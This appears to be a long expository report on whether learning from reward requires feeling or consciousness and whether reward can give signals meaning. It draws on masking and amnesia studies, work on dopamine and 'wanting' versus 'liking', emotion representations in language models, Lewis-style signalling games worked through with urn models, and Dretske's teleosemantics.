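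Even replacing rewards with punishments can leave the learner's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the operator of the skylight sends 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0, and every score starts at −1 instead of 0. Every reward and every score is then one lower than before, so the difference r − Q is unchanged and the learner gives exactly the same answers in every round. Their behaviour therefore gives an observer no reason to say that the first learner was working for treats and the second was avoiding shocks.

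This is a good answer to the puzzle. A program with four numbers can learn to work the skylight, so if that program feels nothing, some learning happens without feeling. But most people who use the box want to show a stronger claim, that feelings contribute nothing even in learners that have them, such as humans. The arithmetic can't show that, because it describes one way to build a learner, and brains may work differently.

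### The occupant can feel

The box is a poor argument for the ambitious claim that learning needs neither consciousness nor feeling, because its human occupant loses their senses but keeps both consciousness and emotion. If the reward feels good, the obvious explanation of the occupant's success is that they came to like giving certain answers.

One remedy would be to replace the occupant with something that has no consciousness. The four-number program would do, but then the box adds nothing to the example. Part of a rat's spinal cord could also serve. James Grau and colleagues (*Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, 1998) cut the spinal cords of rats, so that the lower part had no connection to the brain, and gave a hind leg a shock whenever it dropped below a certain position. The leg soon stayed up most of the time. Other rats received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever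 their own legs were doing, and did not learn to hold their legs up. Few people think that a severed piece of spinal cord feels anything, and its situation resembles that of the person in the box, although it learned only how to hold a leg.

One could also argue that the human brain uses the same rule as the program, and there is some evidence for this. Cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire more than usual when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, which is roughly what r − Q measures. Reducing Suffering collects several studies of this pattern but also notes that many dopamine cells respond to novelty or attention and don't fit the formula.

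Even a shared formula would not settle whether learning needs feeling, because feeling could be how the brain carries out the formula. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much future reward each situation is likely to lead to. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposes that people store at least part of their value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a thought. Someone who has been mugged may feel afraid just thinking about the street where it happened, much as a reinforcement learner passes the low value of a bad state back to the states that lead to it. If Sotala is right, a person's feelings serve the same function as the program's four stored numbers.

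He also cites a simulation by Marinier and Laird (2008), in which an agent with simple emotions learned faster than a standard one. Its emotions were running assessments of how things were going, so it received feedback throughout, while the standard agent received none until it reached its goal. Since these assessments were calculations, the result shows that an emotion's function can help a learner, but it doesn't settle whether the learner has to feel the emotion.

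The remaining option is to keep the human in the box and test experimentally whether people can learn while unaware of the signals, the rule or the reward.

### Learning that people cannot report

The clearest human cases of learning without knowing it come from severe amnesia. In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (2005), Bayley, Frascino and Squire studied two patients with extensive damage to the medial temporal lobes, which people need to form conscious memories of facts and events. The patients saw eight pairs of objects, and one object in each pair was always the right choice. Healthy people learn such a task within a few sessions. The patients learned it gradually over many weeks, even though they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects at the start of each session.

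What they learned was also rigid. When the researchers put all sixteen objects together in front of them and asked for the right ones, their performance collapsed. Their learning was like the table of signals and levers, which gives the right response to each signal and has no other use. The result may not hold for every amnesic patient, since H.M., the best-known one in psychology, had earlier learned little or nothing on a task of this type.

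Bayley and colleagues make a strong case that people can acquire a habit by trial and error with no conscious knowledge of what they have learned. But both patients in the study were awake and looking at the objects on every trial, and were presumably pleased to be right. One explained a choice by saying that he just felt that this was the one. They forgot the experience afterwards, which is different from never having it. Dennett (1978) makes a similar point in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*. If surgeons paralysed a patient and then erased all memory of the operation, the patient would report no pain afterwards but could still have felt it at the time.

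Masking can remove awareness of the signal itself. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues flashed an unfamiliar symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled patterns that hid it. After each flash, the 20 participants chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after a third. The researchers told participants to follow their intuition. Apart from the hidden symbols, this is close to the skylight scene.

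In an average session of 120 trials, participants took the risk on about 24 of the 40 winning trials and 17 of the 40 losing ones, and made £7.50. By the end, 63% of their responses were correct. In a separate test, the same people saw two masked symbols in succession and had to say whether they differed. They were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they rated the winning ones above the losing ones, though nobody recognised any. A Q-learning rule fitted to their choices also predicted activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward.

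For some years this looked like the best evidence that people can learn from reward without noticing the signals. Later experiments have mostly contradicted it. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) first repeated the task with changes meant to make it more sensitive. In a second experiment, they replaced money with a reward that people want without having to learn its worth. They also hid the symbols by a different method, so that symbol, response and reward could overlap in time. In both experiments, they found evidence that no learning had taken place.

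In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (2023), Skora, Livermore and colleagues then set out to repeat the 2008 experiment with its original design, following a plan they had registered in advance. If the effect appeared, they would look for it again with better methods. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) reports that the effect failed to replicate in independent studies.

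The 2024 experiment compared how well the same 38 people learned when symbols were masked and when they were in plain view. Participants had to learn to approach one symbol and avoid another, and every choice won or lost a token. The researchers measured learning by d′, which is zero when responses don't distinguish the two symbols. It was 2.90 when the symbols were in plain view and 0.03 when they were masked. The masked results were about 17 times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned as much as the researchers would have expected. The researchers used a strict criterion for unawareness, discarding any trial in which someone judged correctly whether a symbol was symmetrical and had even a hunch about it. They also excluded 12 people who had too many such trials.

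Skora and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning depends on awareness of the signal, but another of their results makes this harder to interpret. People who had learned the task with the symbols in view still could not respond correctly when the same symbols were masked. Skora and colleagues take this to mean that acting on what one knows also requires awareness. But masking may have left too little of the symbol for any process in the brain to use, conscious or not. Discarding the trials on which people were aware of the symbol would have made this worse, because the most information got through on those trials. If the operator turned down the current on the first wire until the occupant couldn't tell A from B, learning would also stop, but that wouldn't be evidence that learning needs consciousness.

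Some results are positive. In Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai's *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*, people learned from masked signals that, as a group, they could not tell apart better than chance. Other researchers found the effect only when people were attending to the spot where the hidden signal appeared. In *How the brain translates money into force* (2007), people squeezed harder for larger sums of money that they could not report seeing, but this is evidence of an effect on effort, not of learning.

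Reward also seems to affect attention mainly in people who know what signals it. A colour that has signalled a large reward can go on distracting people when it no longer matters. In *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness*, this happened only to participants who were explicitly told about the link between colour and reward, though among the others, the effect grew during the task in those who reported more awareness.

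A correlation like that doesn't establish whether the awareness or the learning came first. *Revisiting Hebb*, an article on how people learn from repeated material, sets two conditions for saying that learning requires awareness. People who report no awareness must show no learning, and in everyone else the awareness must come before the improvement. The masking experiments address the first condition. The second may not hold, because someone who has begun to learn a rule may notice that their guesses keep earning rewards and become aware of the rule as a result.

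On balance, the evidence is against the 2008 result, while the amnesia result stands. Neither kind of experiment tests whether people can learn without feeling, because the participants always knew when they had won. Even if the 2008 paper were entirely correct, the pleasure of winning a pound could still have taught them.

### What feeling might do

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have proposed a specific role for felt pleasure. They distinguish habits, which a signal triggers regardless of what the response now achieves, from goal-directed actions, which depend on knowing what the action leads to and wanting it. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the value of the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar and then falls ill after eating some. If its pressing is goal-directed, it should press less the next time it gets to the lever,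 even before any more sugar arrives.

In Balleine and Dickinson (1991), *Instrumental Performance Following Reinforcer Devaluation Depends upon Incentive Learning*, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again after their illness. Rats that had not tasted it again kept pressing, even though they would apparently have found the sugar disgusting. In later work, Balleine and Dickinson gave rats an anti-sickness drug before they tasted the sugar again, and the effect on pressing was weaker. It seems that the rats had to experience the sugar as nasty before they could act on that.

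In *Hedonics* (2010), Dickinson and Balleine concluded that feeling connects two systems in the brain that cannot exchange information directly. One reacts to food and illness, and the other plans actions. The first system produces a pleasant or unpleasant experience, and the planning system learns from that experience what the outcome is worth. If this is correct, an agent that plans needs feelings in a way that one that acts from habit does not.

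The skylight scene doesn't count against this theory, because thousands of rounds of the same two answers tend to produce a habit, as they did in the amnesic patients. To test the theory, the operator would have to change what the reward is worth to the occupant and see whether the answers changed before the occupant next received it. Still, the rat experiments show only that planning depends on an evaluation made on contact with the food. A programmer could reproduce the pattern with a stored value for sugar that changes only when the program registers a taste. A rat could plausibly make this evaluation by feeling, and the nausea drug makes that more plausible, but the experiments don't rule out an evaluation that the rat doesn't feel.

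The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people whose emotions no longer guided their decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes one he calls Elliot, who had lost tissue at the front of his brain because of a tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he made a series of ruinous decisions about work, money and marriage, and talked about them without distress. Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on "somatic markers", bodily reactions that past experience has attached to particular options. On his account, a bad option produces something like a jolt in the stomach, and the person drops it without having to work through all the consequences.

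Damasio and his colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which people pick cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but have such heavy penalties that ten cards lose $250 on average. The other two pay $50 a card and gain $250 over ten cards. Healthy people gradually move to the $50 decks. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy people began to sweat slightly when about to choose from the bad decks, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. Patients with damage like Elliot's showed no such reaction and kept choosing badly, including some who could say which decks were bad.

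These results count against the claim that emotion plays no part in learning, but they support the claim that consciousness plays none. Damasio uses "emotion" for a bodily response and "feeling" for the experience of it, and he accepts that the response can guide people without being felt. *Emotion-based learning*, a review of research on the gambling task, describes an amnesic patient, SL, who seems to have been guided in this way. Over three weekly sessions, he did about as well as healthy people, although the researchers moved the good and bad decks around between sessions and he could not recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. The review adds that not all amnesic patients can do this.

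Other researchers have questioned both halves of the argument. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that most could identify the better decks by the time they were choosing well, so the bodily reactions may not have come before conscious knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks look attractive at first because the penalties come later. When they moved some losses near the start, patients with the relevant damage did as well as other players. The patients may have been able to learn from losses but had trouble giving up an early preference.

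The body's reaction may also depend on awareness. People's hearts normally slow after a mistake. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that this happens only when people are aware of what they are responding to. If other somatic markers behave the same way, it will be harder to argue that emotion can guide people without consciousness.

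Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka accept that simple learning needs no consciousness and look for a kind that does. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they propose "unlimited associative learning" as a marker of consciousness in animals. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features as well as single ones, and put together new sequences of actions. It can also connect a signal with a reward that comes after a gap, build on what it has learned to learn something else, and revise the value of what it knows.

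Ginsburg and Jablonka start from features that many theories attribute to even the simplest conscious being. Such a being combines separate features into one scene, attends to some things over others, holds information for a short time, makes that information widely available in the brain, evaluates what happens to it, and distinguishes itself from the rest of the world. They argue that an animal could not have unlimited associative learning without all of these abilities. So an animal that learns this way probably has all of them, and therefore some form of experience. They find evidence of this kind of learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, such as octopuses.

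The person working the skylight does none of this, but a harder version of the box could require it. The operator might reward "left" after A and after B but not after the two together, leave ten seconds between the pattern and the reward, and later reverse the rules. If an animal coped with all of that, Ginsburg and Jablonka would have good reason to think it conscious. The human evidence fits their view reasonably well. Skora and colleagues note that people seem able to learn simple associations between unseen stimuli, but fail when they have to select an action and connect it with a signal and an outcome.

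A marker is only evidence, though, and its strength depends on the learner. A programmer can write software that handles combinations, delays and reversals without trying to reproduce the other features on the list. So even if Ginsburg and Jablonka are right about every animal that has evolved, their argument doesn't show that a machine with the same learning abilities feels anything. It also doesn't show that experience causes the learning, since the same arrangement of the brain could produce both.

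### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that wanting something and enjoying it are separate processes in the brain. Much of the intuition that reward must feel good comes from treating them as the same. Berridge measures "liking" in rats by their facial expressions, since they lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, as human babies do. He measures "wanting" by how hard they will work for a reward. In experiments by Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998), rats with almost no dopamine would not feed themselves, but they showed the normal signs of liking sugar when the researchers put it in their mouths.

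Raising or lowering dopamine reliably changes how much animals and people want a reward, but often doesn't change how much they enjoy it, according to a 2011 review by Berridge and Morten Kringelbach quoted in Reducing Suffering. This is evidence against the older view that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. Since dopamine is also the best candidate for the brain's version of r − Q, the signal that adjusts behaviour is probably not a feeling of pleasure.

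The salt experiments that Sotala describes show the separation especially clearly. Rats normally dislike very salty water and avoid it. When their bodies are short of salt, they start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition and found that they now like it. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Dickinson and Balleine's theory, in which an animal must experience a food's new value before acting on it. Dickinson and Balleine can reply that the rats are responding to cues for salt, which is different from planning how to get some. Even so, at least one kind of motivation can change to suit the body's needs without any pleasure to guide it.

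Liking may not always be conscious. Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces, but reported no change in how they felt. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks because he means a reaction in the brain that usually comes with pleasure but can perhaps occur without it.

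Pleasure could still play a part in learning. Something has to determine how large a reward is, and for the taste of sugar that may well be a process that people feel. A person addicted to a drug may want it more and more while enjoying it less, but the early enjoyment could have helped start the wanting. Berridge's work does rule out inferring that an animal enjoyed a reward just because the reward changed its behaviour. The person in the box might develop a strong urge to close the skylight without getting any pleasure from doing so.

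### Could a very simple learner feel something?

This report has so far assumed that the four-number program feels nothing. Brian Tomasik, who also wrote the story about the pole, doubts this in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). He thinks that present-day reinforcement learners have very small but nonzero moral importance. He argues that sentience comes in degrees, that artificial reinforcement learning copies some of what animal brains do in simplified form, and that these operations are relevant to how well an animal's life goes.

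Tomasik's argument depends mostly on its first step, the view that consciousness is physical and that "conscious" is a label people apply to certain clusters of physical processes, much as they apply "table" to certain objects. No single component makes something a table, and he expects that none makes a mind conscious. He also argues from evolution that if sentience had appeared all at once, two completely unconscious parents must at some point have had a conscious child, although the brains of parents and children hardly differ.

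Tomasik applies this to deliberately trivial machines. One program checks a variable called "mood" and prints "smile" or "cry" accordingly. It crudely reflects on its own state, but he would not call it appreciably conscious. Another example is a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy that picks out the reading furthest from normal, broadcasts it to the rest of its program, changes its behaviour, and can later report what happened. This roughly satisfies global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when the brain makes it available to all its parts. He considers the robot marginally sentient.

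The evolutionary argument is good evidence that there is no sharp boundary between sentient and non-sentient creatures. It is weaker evidence that the simplest learners are sentient, because sentience could have increased gradually from zero. Tomasik argues more cautiously that people who reject degrees of consciousness should still give some probability to the idea that a reinforcement learner has experiences. That is hard to dispute, but a small probability of experience is not the same as a small amount of it, and the probability tells us little about how learning works.

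Tomasik accepts the deflationary account of how the program learns, and he doesn't think feelings are an additional cause. He holds that a feeling is a certain kind of process. On this view, asking whether humans could learn without feeling playing any part means asking whether they could learn without the brain processes that people call feeling, and those processes may contribute a great deal. People who think of experience as something beyond the mechanism can much more easily imagine removing it and leaving the learning intact, but then they have to explain how experience ever affects what anyone does or says.

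### Emotion and valence in AI systems

Since about 2024, researchers have been testing versions of these questions on language models. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues told several models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, then added that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain of a stated intensity. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. In an animal, this behavior would be some evidence that it feels pain. But a language model was trained on many descriptions of people avoiding severe pain, so it could make the same choices by predicting what a person would do.

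More recently, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, the AI company where they work. These representations are patterns in the model's internal activity. Researchers can test what a pattern does by strengthening or weakening it and watching how the output changes, a technique known as steering. Anthropic's explanation, in its own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, is that training pushes a model to act like a character with human characteristics, so it may be natural for the model to develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

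Other groups are now asking how general these patterns are. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extracts patterns for six related emotions, separately from text and images. It tests whether their relations to one another and their effects on behaviour stay the same across models. It also cites earlier 2026 work in which a model's emotions form a hierarchy similar to the ones psychologists have drawn up for people. It notes that successfully moving one pattern between models doesn't show that the whole group has kept its structure.

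If emotion means a state that changes how a system behaves, these studies suggest that language models have something like it. They are weaker evidence on whether learning needs feeling, because they examine models that have already been trained, and a pattern that affects a trained model's answers may not have played any part in its training. The patterns could also come from pre-training, since representing fear helps a model predict what frightened people write, whether or not the model feels fear. Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford University, says it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us anything about those in a brain.

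Asking a model whether it feels anything doesn't help much, because it can produce "I am suffering" and "I am only a tool" with equal fluency, depending on its training and on what the user has written. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. He inserted the pattern for a concept into the model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So some reports do depend on internal states, though unreliably, and noticing an inserted concept is very different from noticing a pain.

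Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, use scientific theories of consciousness to list properties that people can look for in an AI system. The list, which goes back to their 2023 report, includes learning from feedback to pursue goals. This is one of many properties, and none is meant to be decisive. Engineers can also add several of them on purpose, which raises the same doubt as the smoke machine.

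Even if a model were conscious, its training signal would not reveal what felt good to it. Many methods for training language models by reward score several attempts at the same problem and subtract the average from each score. An attempt that scores 0.6 becomes more likely if the average was 0.4 and less likely if the average was 0.8. If feeling depended on the score, the attempt would feel the same in both cases, but if it depended on the difference from the average, the attempt would feel good in the first case and bad in the second. Berridge's rat experiments suggest that feeling might depend on neither, and no theory of valence yet has enough support to decide between these possibilities.

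## The case that reward can give symbols meaning

By the end of training, the person in the box closes the skylight whenever pattern A arrives. Whether A has come to mean "rain" depends partly on what counts as meaning. For a signal this simple, the main candidates are how it is used, what information it carries, and what it is supposed to indicate.

### Use, information and function

Theories that explain meaning by use go back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a builder calling out "slab" to an assistant, who then brings one. On this view, an assistant who reliably does the right thing when he hears the word knows more or less what it means. In *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) propose a way to train AI systems based on a similar idea, that a learner understands language when it can use language to reach its goals.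 In their simplest version, a "parent" program that already knows the language helps a "child" program only when the child asks in words, so the child must learn the words to complete its task.

If meaning is use, reward gives pattern A its meaning, because reward gave A the only use it has for the occupant. But the occupant can do only one thing with A, while someone who knows the word "rain" can ask whether it will rain tomorrow, deny that it is raining now, or conclude that the washing is getting wet. A is therefore more like the order "slab" in Wittgenstein's builders' language than like a weather report.

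Gauthier and Mordatch would also want more than the box provides, since they think a language learner needs a world that is not only linguistic. In their example, a learner is carrying eggs and knows its surroundings only through text. It asks whether there is a table nearby, is told there is one to its left, and puts the eggs down. The table is missing a leg, so the eggs slide off and break. A learner that could see the table might have noticed the missing leg, but nobody would think to ask whether the table had all its legs.

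Carrying information is different from having meaning. Smoke carries information about fire because fires produce smoke, and pattern A carries information about rain because the operator sends it when it rains. It already did so in the first round, when the occupant was guessing, so the information did not come from the occupant's rewards. Pattern A also carries information about more things than it could mean, including clouds, wet pavements and the position of the operator's finger. And information can't be false. If the operator starts sending A on dry days too, A carries less information about rain, whereas a person who says "it's raining" on a dry day is wrong.

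Functions allow for error. When steam from a shower sets off a smoke alarm, the alarm is false because the manufacturer gave the device the function of indicating smoke. Nobody designed the occupant's brain to indicate rain, so if the activity that A produces there has that function, the function must have come from somewhere else. The best case for the meaning claim is that the function came from reward.

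### Two players who start without a code

The operator in the skylight scene chose the code beforehand. In a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969), the players must arrive at a code themselves. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both win if the act suits the state. Lewis's players were rational and could reason about what the other was likely to do. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) studied players who learn only by becoming more likely to repeat what has worked.

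To play this game with the skylight, the operator gives up the fixed code and becomes the sender. The operator has one urn for rain and one for dry weather, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The occupant has one urn for pattern A and one for pattern B, each starting with one ball marked "left" and one marked "right". The weather is chosen independently each round, with rain and dry weather equally likely. The operator draws a ball from the urn for the current weather and sends the pattern marked on it. The occupant then draws a ball from the urn for that pattern and gives the answer marked on it. Both players put their balls back. If the skylight ends up closed in the rain or open in the dry, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the urn it came from. Otherwise the urns stay as they are.

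The extra ball is the whole of the reward, and neither player has to feel anything. Here is one way the first five rounds could go:

| Round | What happens | Rain urn | Dry urn | Pattern A urn | Pattern B urn | Chance of winning the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 1 left, 1 right | 1 left, 1 right | 0.500 |
| 1 | Rain, A, left: win | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 2 left, 1 right | 1 left, 1 right | 0.514 |
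| 2 | Dry, A, left: loss | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 2 left, 1 right | 1 left, 1 right | 0.514 |
| 3 | Dry, B, right: win | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 2 left, 1 right | 1 left, 2 right | 0.556 |
| 4 | Rain, A, left: win | 3 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 3 left, 1 right | 1 left, 2 right | 0.587 |
| 5 | Rain, B, left: win | 3 A, 2 B | 1 A, 2 B | 3 left, 1 right | 2 left, 2 right | 0.533 |

In round 1, every draw has a probability of 1/2. After the win, the operator has a 2/3 chance of sending A the next time it rains, and the occupant has a 2/3 chance of answering A with "left". In round 2 it is dry, and the operator still draws A with probability 1/2. The occupant answers A by closing the skylight with probability 2/3, a mistake made more likely by the earlier win. In round 3, the operator happens to draw B and the occupant "right", and the other half of a code starts to form. Round 4 repeats the events of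 round 1, but the chance of drawing A and then "left" in the rain is now 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, up from 1/4.

In round 5, it is raining, the operator draws B (probability 1/4) and the occupant answers "left" (probability 1/3). The skylight closes, so the players win and each adds a ball. The win is also a setback, because the balls belong to the opposite code.

The last column follows from a formula in the proof by Argiento and colleagues. Let a and b be the numbers of A and B balls in the rain urn, and c and d the numbers of A and B balls in the dry urn. The occupant's urns always contain matching numbers, because every win adds a ball on both sides. The chance of winning the next round is

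1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

After round 4, for example, a is 3, b and c are 1 and d is 2, which gives 1/2 + 25/288, or 0.587. A square can't be negative, so before the weather is known the players never have less than an even chance. They have exactly an even chance when ad = bc, which means the operator's choice of pattern doesn't depend on the weather. So the players do better than guessing only if the patterns carry some information about the weather. The patterns carry none at the start, about 0.13 bits after round 4 and 1 bit in a finished code. In this game, unlike in the original skylight scene, reward creates the information as well as the use made of it.

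Argiento and colleagues proved that the players' share of wins approaches 100% with probability one. On average, A comes to go with rain and B with dry weather in half of all runs, and the reverse happens in the other half. Whether A or B goes with rain depends on chance in the early draws, much as it is an accident that English speakers say "rain" and French speakers say "pluie".

The difficult part of the proof is showing that the players can't settle on anything worse. Babbling, where the operator ignores the weather and the occupant ignores the patterns, could in principle go on forever, but it is unstable. Chance draws keep producing small differences between the rain urn and the dry urn, and on average, reward makes them larger. Argiento and colleagues also had to rule out one pattern dropping out of use before a code forms. The theorem is about the limit, so it doesn't guarantee a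 good code after any particular number of rounds.

The learning rule has a basis outside the proof, in research on animal behavior. Under this rule, a learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has accumulated. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that this is the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's matching law.

### Where the result stops holding

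Success is much less certain in larger games. Suppose there are three kinds of weather (rain, snow and sun), three patterns and three answers. The operator might end up sending the first pattern for both rain and snow, and either of the other two for sun. The occupant then always answers correctly when it is sunny, but has to guess between rain and snow, so they win two-thirds of the time. Neither can do better by changing alone. The occupant can't tell rain from snow, and the operator gains nothing by sending different patterns for them if the occupant doesn't respond to the difference.

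In simulations, Argiento and colleagues found that three-state games sometimes seemed to end in codes like this and sometimes in perfect ones. They left open whether the imperfect codes were permanent or would eventually break down. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) proves that, for any number of states and signals, players can end up in imperfect codes permanently. In Jeffrey Barrett's simulations (2006), players got stuck in such codes in roughly one run in ten with three states and in more than half of runs with eight.

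A player stuck in such a code has still learned something, because the first pattern carries the information that it is raining or snowing. A defender of the meaning claim can say that the pattern means "rain or snow", since many words in human languages also cover two things. But the result shows that reward does not always produce as precise a code as the situation allows.

Even the two-state game can fail if one state is more common. If nine days in ten are dry, an occupant who always opens the skylight wins 90% of the time, and simulations suggest that players can settle on always opening it and ignore the patterns. Other changes do less harm. With two kinds of weather and three patterns, the extra pattern seems to become a synonym for one of the others. Simulations also suggest that players always learn to communicate when a third player stands between the sender and the receiver, sees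 only the sender's signal and passes on a signal of their own.

The game also leaves the translation of the signals partly open. In the finished code, "it is raining" and "close the skylight" are equally good translations of A, because closing the skylight is the right answer exactly when it is raining. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks many simple signals are descriptions and instructions at once, which seems reasonable here.

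A code can form only because the operator sees the weather and winning depends on it. If the operator were blindfolded and drew from the same urn every time, the occupant's chance of winning would stay at one half. If a closed skylight won in all weathers, the occupant would learn to close it whatever the pattern. Any difference between the operator's choices in rain and in dry weather would then be accidental, and the occupant would not use it.

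Box 1 has no sender, and in Legg and Hutter's version the reward depends only on the action just taken. Reward could never produce a signal for rain there, because nothing in the box is connected to rain. The skylight scene with the first wire disconnected is less clear-cut, but the reward wire is still a link to the world, because each reward is evidence about the weather. So the signalling results support the claim that meaning can come from reward together with a link to the world, but not the claim that it can come from reward alone.

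### Signals that learning has given a job

Teleosemantic theories are the best-developed reply to someone who accepts all this but says the players have only learned habits that happen to fit together. On these theories, a signal represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts that pumped. In the same way, if some brain activity helped early frogs survive by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is the function of the same activity in modern frogs. When a frog snaps at a drifting seed, the activity has not performed that function, and the frog's brain has represented something false. Such errors are possible because selection gave the activity a function, and they would not be possible if the activity merely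 carried information.

Millikan, who set out one of the first full theories of this sort in 1984, looks mainly at whatever uses the signal. On her theory, a signal represents the condition that normally has to hold for its users to succeed in the way that explains why they exist. For the frog, that condition is probably the presence of food, because catching flies helped its ancestors only when the flies fed them. In the box, it normally has to be raining for answering "left" to A to succeed, so A would represent rain.

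Fred Dretske gave learning a more important role. His argument, mostly from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), goes roughly like this:

1. An internal state indicates some condition if, in the animal's normal surroundings, the state occurs only when the condition holds. Indication is a matter of fact and needs no interpreter.
2. Indicating something isn't enough to make that fact matter to what the animal does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she is singing have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.
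3. Suppose that a certain movement brings a reward when the condition holds and otherwise doesn't. If an internal state indicates the condition, then making the movement whenever that state occurs will keep earning rewards.
4. Reward strengthens the connection between the state and the movement. It does so because the state indicates the condition, since the movement would have earned few rewards after a state that didn't.
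5. So the fact that the state indicates the condition helps explain why the state now causes the movement. Learning has given the state a job, which is to indicate the condition.
6. A state with that job can do it badly. If it occurs when the condition doesn't hold, it misrepresents the animal's surroundings.

Dretske distinguished between what triggers a behaviour and what explains why the brain is wired to produce it. An internal brain state triggers the movement when it occurs, but the brain is wired that way because the state has indicated something in the past. This is how the state's meaning can affect what the animal does.

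He didn't think evolution could do the same for an individual animal. A frog's genes wire it to snap at flies, and it would be wired that way even if its own fly detector had never indicated a fly. What the detector indicates in that frog therefore doesn't help explain the wiring, whereas it does in an animal that has learned from reward.

The occupant of Box 2 fits this description closely. The brain activity that pattern A produces in the occupant indicates rain, because the operator sends A when it rains. The operator rewards "left" in the rain, so "left" after this activity keeps earning rewards, and the connection between them grows stronger. If the operator had sent A and B at random, "left" would have earned rewards no more often after A than after B, and the connection would not have formed. So the activity now causes "left" because it indicated rain in the past. If someone sprays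 the window with a hose and the operator sends A by mistake, the occupant closes the skylight on a dry day and is wrong about the weather.

The argument doesn't require the reward to feel good, so someone who accepts the learning claim can accept the argument too. It also answers part of the complaint that the four-lever table would look the same whatever W stood for. For Dretske, what W means depends on why each lever came to be paired with its signal, and that history can differ between two identical tables.

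In Dretske's account, reward can only give a function to an internal state that already indicates something, so the ability to detect that thing must come first. Burfoot's rabbit could learn from one poisonous leaf only because it could already tell that leaf from the others. Likewise, the occupant's brain must already respond differently to A and B before reward can give that difference a function.

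### Does A mean "rain" or "left pays"?

The activity in the occupant's brain indicates rain, but also pulses on the wire and a press of the operator's button, so we can ask why learning would give it the job of indicating rain rather than one of these. Dretske discussed a similar problem with some bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. We could say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, or only the direction of magnetic north. On the second interpretation, a bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims to its death without having represented anything falsely.

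His solution was to consider animals that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose the operator adds a wire carrying vibrations from the roof, and the occupant learns to answer "left" to these as well. If the occupant could keep learning new signs of rain indefinitely, no fixed list of pulses would cover everything that produces "left", but the signs would all have rain in common. This seems a good reason to say that an occupant with many sources of evidence represents rain, but the original occupant has only one wire.

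A might also mean "left will earn a reward", and extra wires don't rule this out. In every round of the occupant's training, it was raining exactly when "left" would earn a reward. The history that is supposed to fix the meaning of A therefore fits both meanings equally well, and more rounds of the same kind wouldn't change that.

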